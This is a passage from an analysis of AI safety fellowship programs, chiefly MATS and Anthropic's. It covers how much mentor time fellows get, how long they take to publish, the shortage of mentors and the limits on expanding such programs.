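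There is a little direct evidence on how far the two goals overlap. MATS grades each fellow's research plan. In winter 2023–24, 60 of the 100 points were for identifying a threat from AI and explaining how the research could help. The grading has since changed but still seems to cover risk reduction. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared later plans with mentor ratings and publications.

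| Program | Correlation with mentor ratings | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| 8 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Fellows with highly graded plans were no more likely to publish, and their mentors rated them only slightly higher, if at all. Explaining why research matters and getting it published may be different skills. But the grades may also be unreliable, and few fellows in the ninth program had had time to publish. The correlations also cannot show which projects reduced risk, because the graders judged only plans.

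Publication is a reasonable check on whether the work is sound, but whether the question was worth asking depends more on the mentor. MATS tries to judge this when it chooses mentors, partly by asking trusted experts how much each applicant's agenda could reduce catastrophic risk. In one selection round, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors and relatively many of those working on evaluations, oversight and control. Fellows admitted afterwards could choose only from the mentors MATS had accepted.

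### From a completed task to an independent agenda

The measures are easier to interpret alongside the rough scale below, which shows how much the newcomer decided. There is less evidence on time toward the bottom of the scale.

| Grade | What the newcomer decides | Evidence on time |
|---|---|---|
| Completed task | How to do an assigned piece of work | Probably weeks for an experienced programmer, though no program publishes a figure |
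| Joint paper on a mentor's question | How to run and explain the experiments | **4 to 11 months** to a typical MATS fellow's first publication; about 3 months for the fastest Anthropic projects |
| Leading a paper on a mentor's question | Which experiments come next and what they prove | About 6 months for Panickssery and 5 to 11 for Arditi, counted to the preprint |
| Original question | What is worth studying | Under 7 months from the start of MATS for Panickssery's refusal idea; most of two years, part time, for Steven Byrnes to win funding |
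| Independent agenda | What a group of people should study | **Just over a year** from the start of MATS to Jesse Hoogland's first-author preprint |

The times in the table are measured from different starting points, and the last three rows describe people who succeeded. Panickssery's idea also grew out of the steering method she had worked on as a fellow, so she had less new ground to cover than someone looking for a question in an unfamiliar area. The lower grades will probably take most newcomers longer than the times in the table.

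A higher grade means more independence, but not necessarily more value. The fellow whose work went into Anthropic's safeguards may have done more for safety than someone whose original agenda nobody else took up. Employers need people at every grade, and an engineer who reliably completes difficult tasks may never want to set an agenda.

A program's contribution is hardest to judge for the largest outcomes, such as new research organizations. One respondent quoted in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was already doing a PhD in machine learning and independent alignment research before he joined the program, but he credits MATS with letting the founders get to know one another's work. The respondent who discussed Timaeus, the organization Hoogland directs, was less certain, calling the program's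 influence "very hard to say" and guessing that something like the agenda would have appeared anyway, more than a year later.

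## Mentor time and larger intakes

Almost all the fellows in these records had regular help from an experienced researcher. MATS could probably admit somewhat more people without slowing them down, since it has turned away strong applicants and would-be mentors. But if programs took on several times as many newcomers at short notice, those newcomers would probably take longer to produce research than past fellows did, because supervisors take years to gain experience and most have their own research to do.

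### How much supervision fellows get

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and about 20 mentors, or roughly three fellows per mentor. Fellows estimated that their mentor spent an average of 3 hours a week communicating with them, with a median of 2. If all of that time was one-on-one, the average mentor spent more than nine hours a week communicating with fellows, almost a quarter of a working week. The true figure is lower because some mentors met fellows in groups.

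For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Fellows did not necessarily get more attention than before, because the 100 may include people who spend very little time on each project. In the large stream that includes Anthropic's researchers, each project has one primary mentor, and co-mentors join meetings as needed.

Mentor time also differs between streams. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. They also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. In Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream, the only scheduled meeting is a one-hour group meeting each week, although Conmy often arranges more.

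Research managers reduce mentors' workload, partly by warning them about problems early. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow and the median mentor each said that having a research manager helped them accomplish 10% more. But the median mentor gained only four productive hours over the ten weeks. Research managers can keep a project on schedule but often can't tell a fellow which experiment to run next, and 40% of mentors who had one thought their manager could use more research experience.

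Fellows also learn from each other. Thirty-eight percent of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest chose their peers. A larger intake provides more peers, but the program still has to find the mentors.

### Mentor hours for 120 and 1,000 fellows

Neel Nanda's stream gets good results with little scheduled supervision. He meets each pair of fellows for 90 minutes a week, which is 45 minutes per fellow and six hours in total for all eight. The table shows the weekly mentor time that larger groups would need at his rate and at three higher rates, which assume that fellows do not share their mentor's time.

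| Mentor time per fellow each week | 120 fellows | 1,000 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (Nanda's meetings) | **90 hours** | **750 hours** |
| 1 hour (MATS's stated minimum) | 120 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 2 hours (median, winter 2023–24) | 240 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 3 hours (average, winter 2023–24) | 360 hours | 3,000 hours |

Even at Nanda's rate of eight fellows per mentor, 1,000 fellows would need 125 mentors. At three per mentor, as in winter 2023–24, they would need more than 300. In 2024 MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The field has grown since then, but many of its newer members are recent fellows.

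Nanda's rate is a low estimate because it covers only scheduled meetings. It leaves out his messages to fellows between meetings and any time he spends reading drafts. It also leaves out the time he spends reading applications, running the five-week trial and helping some of the people who do not get past it. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he warns those who reach the trial that "there's one of me and 30+ of you".

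The trial is probably one reason that 45 minutes is enough. Nanda expects fellows to work independently, and he watches them do a research sprint before admitting them. People admitted without a similar test would probably need more of his time.

Mentors also still supervise fellows from earlier programs. MATS now runs three programs a year. Suppose each had 120 fellows and 78% of them extended, as in summer 2025. With six-month extensions, about 140 extension fellows would need a mentor at a time, and with 12-month extensions, about 280 would. Extension fellows meet their mentors less often, but they would outnumber fellows in the main phase.

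### What mentors give up

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what they would have less time for if they took on one more fellow. Of these mentors, 95% said their own projects and 20% said their other fellows.

Mentors' time is also expensive. MATS asked mentors how large a grant they would value as much as their research manager's help. Among those whose research manager had saved them time, the answers implied an average value of $690 an hour. At that rate, three hours a week for ten weeks comes to about $21,000 per fellow. When seeking donations for the 2026 programs, Kidd estimated that each additional fellow costs MATS $40,800, so the mentor's time could add about half as much again. But the hourly figure rests on at most 15 answers, and it could be too high because a research manager's help may be worth more than the hours it saves.

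Mentors still seemed to find the work worthwhile. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10. The benefits they most often named were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, and advancing AI safety or their own projects. But far fewer than expected said mentoring had advanced their own research agenda. MATS thinks first-time mentors had hoped to achieve more than was possible in ten weeks.

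One mentor said that a project on testing interpretability methods would not have happened without the fellows. Another thought the fellows' research mattered less than the practice at mentoring, which let the mentor take on more people three to six months sooner.

The benefit can be much larger for a team that recruits from its fellows. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program Lead, Alignment Science* preserves a job posting in which Anthropic said that a majority of the team's recent papers and new hires had come from collaborations through its fellowship and similar programs. Anthropic did not say in the posting how many papers the team's researchers would have written in the time they spent supervising.

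That missing figure is needed to work out a fellow's net contribution:

net contribution = fellow's output − research the mentor gave up

Suppose a mentor would otherwise write two papers in a working year of 2,000 hours. Spending three hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks takes 36 hours, in which the mentor would have written about 0.04 of a paper. MATS has produced about 0.35 papers per participant. If all the papers were equally valuable, the fellow would add nearly ten times as much as the mentor lost. If supervision took ten hours a week, the fellow would still add about three times as much as the mentor lost.

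The calculation favors the program in several ways. It leaves out supervision during the extension, and it counts papers that fellows would have written anyway. A senior researcher's paper may be worth several times as much as a newcomer's. And 0.35 is an average, but the people added when a program expands are probably less promising than those it would have admitted first. A fellow who needs ten hours of help a week and produces nothing has a negative net contribution, at least in the short term.

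Over time, fellows can become mentors. Jesse Hoogland was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23 and a mentor a year later. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, goes further and argues that many recent hires at AI safety organizations would have more impact if they helped found organizations that bring in and develop other people. Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS, so it has already put money behind that view. The argument also depends on newcomers finding supervisors.

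### Are there enough supervisors?

For winter 2024–25, MATS had more prospective mentors than it could use. Eighty-seven people applied to mentor, and together they expected to take 223 fellows, nearly three times the 80 places available. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10 and some who scored between 5 and 7.

A year earlier, MATS lacked the money to give most mentors as many fellows as they asked for, and it described the applicants who narrowly missed a place as generally quite talented. So in those two winters MATS could have grown without running out of willing mentors, though the additional mentors would have had lower ratings on average.

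In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a more serious shortage. They said technical organizations had too few senior people, and each of them could mentor only a limited number of newcomers before quality suffered. Organizations therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision. Teichman calls the report a synthesis of impressions, and it mostly doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view.

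Both accounts could be accurate. A MATS mentor agrees to a few hours a week for one season, perhaps with an extension, while an employer has to supervise a new hire for as long as the hire needs it. Some mentor applicants may also have been too junior to run a team. A few large employers had people free to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

According to the interviews, three months is often too short to tell whether someone is an independent researcher or just works well under close supervision. Cutting each fellow's mentor time would most slow down the fellows who need close supervision, and a program would have trouble identifying them beforehand. Some organizations suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates. But fellows would produce less research, so trials would help employers find people without helping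 many newcomers publish.

The interviewees also expected that within two to five years, automation would reduce demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd similarly said that organizations had mostly wanted people who could run many experiments quickly, but that this was starting to change as coding agents made the engineering easier.

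Coding agents could make mentors' time even scarcer. A physicist who can get working code in an afternoon will reach a first result sooner and then need advice on what to try next. A fellow who used to bring one result to the weekly meeting might bring five. First papers could appear faster in a small program, but a large one would run short of people to judge the results. Nobody seems to have measured this, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up.

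*Industrializing a small field* (2026) summarizes Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because mentor capacity does not grow with demand. As an alternative to supervision, Kane proposes research bounties, which are payments for solving set problems. MATS turns down about 94% of its applicants, but there is no good evidence that nearly all of them are qualified. Bounties would require fewer weekly meetings, but someone would still have to choose the problems and judge the answers. They would probably be better suited to people who already know how to do research than to people who are still learning.

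### Have ratings held up as MATS grew?

MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports stable mentor ratings across four programs. The number of fellows hardly grew during those programs, so the ratings are little evidence that MATS can grow without fellows getting worse.

| Program | Fellows | Average mentor rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 63 | different questions |
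| 6 (summer 2024) | about 90 | 7.2–7.3 |
| 7 (winter 2025) | at least 73 | 7.2–7.3 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 98 | 7.2–7.3 |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 87 | 7.5 |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 120 planned | none by May 2026 |

MATS grew substantially just before the sixth program and again just after the ninth. The stable ratings in between are therefore weak evidence about the effects of growth, especially since mentors may grade fellows against their current group. Applicant numbers also rose over this period, which gave mentors more people to choose from and could have hidden a decline in supervision.

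If the ratings for the tenth program are just as high, they will show that MATS can expand when it also adds mentors, but not what happens when each mentor takes on more fellows.

In summer 2024, the median MATS fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow. In winter 2024–25, MATS expected the median fellow to share one with two others. By May 2026, 76% of the summer fellows and 77% of the winter fellows had a tracked publication, even though the winter fellows had started seven months later. Going from two fellows per mentor to three does not seem to have done much harm, but the evidence is limited and the two programs differed in other ways. Going from three to ten could be much worse. MATS could check by comparing how long fellows in small and large streams took to publish, allowing for the mentor's experience.

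Anthropic's fellowship has grown much faster, from a planned 10 to 15 fellows in early 2025 to a total of more than 200 by autumn 2026. This growth may have slowed fellows down, but the publication figures for the first cohort and the whole program are not comparable enough to show whether it did.

### Expanding at short notice

The field already takes in more than 1,000 fellows a year. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programs, wrote in 2026 that more than 20 research fellowships had launched in recent years and that they expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. If each spent three months in a program, 500 to 625 would be taking part at any one time. The publication figures don't show how quickly fellows in other programs publish, because they come mostly from MATS and Anthropic, which are among the most selective.

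MATS has expanded in steps. Its first autumn program was in 2026, and MATS described the move to three programs a year as a way to expand capacity. Kidd had already been raising money for it.

To add 1,000 fellows within a few months, an organization would have to shorten or skip much of what MATS does before a program begins. MATS approached about 30 potential advisors to get the 12 who rated its mentors. Applicants go through several stages and then wait months to start, and Nanda's also go through the trial. Dropping these steps would save time, but some of them may be why fellows publish quickly.

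Programs could also run out of good projects. A thousand fellows working in pairs need 500 research questions that a pair can answer in a few months. Anthropic's fastest early projects built on methods and findings its researchers already had, and a new mentor with eight fellows may not have four questions of that quality ready.

MATS and Anthropic are now trying to bring in more senior people. The MATS Residency, announced in August 2026, gives experienced researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda. One track is for people moving from fields such as machine learning and policy, but not for people new to research.

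The Anthropic Residency lasts six weeks to six months and is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. They do not need a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, skills it increasingly needs. It still gives every resident a mentor and time for self-study.

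Residents will therefore use some mentor time before they can add to it. MATS plans to accept up to 30 residents a year. If all 30 later became mentors and took three fellows each, they could supervise 90 people, fewer than MATS planned to admit in summer 2026 alone.
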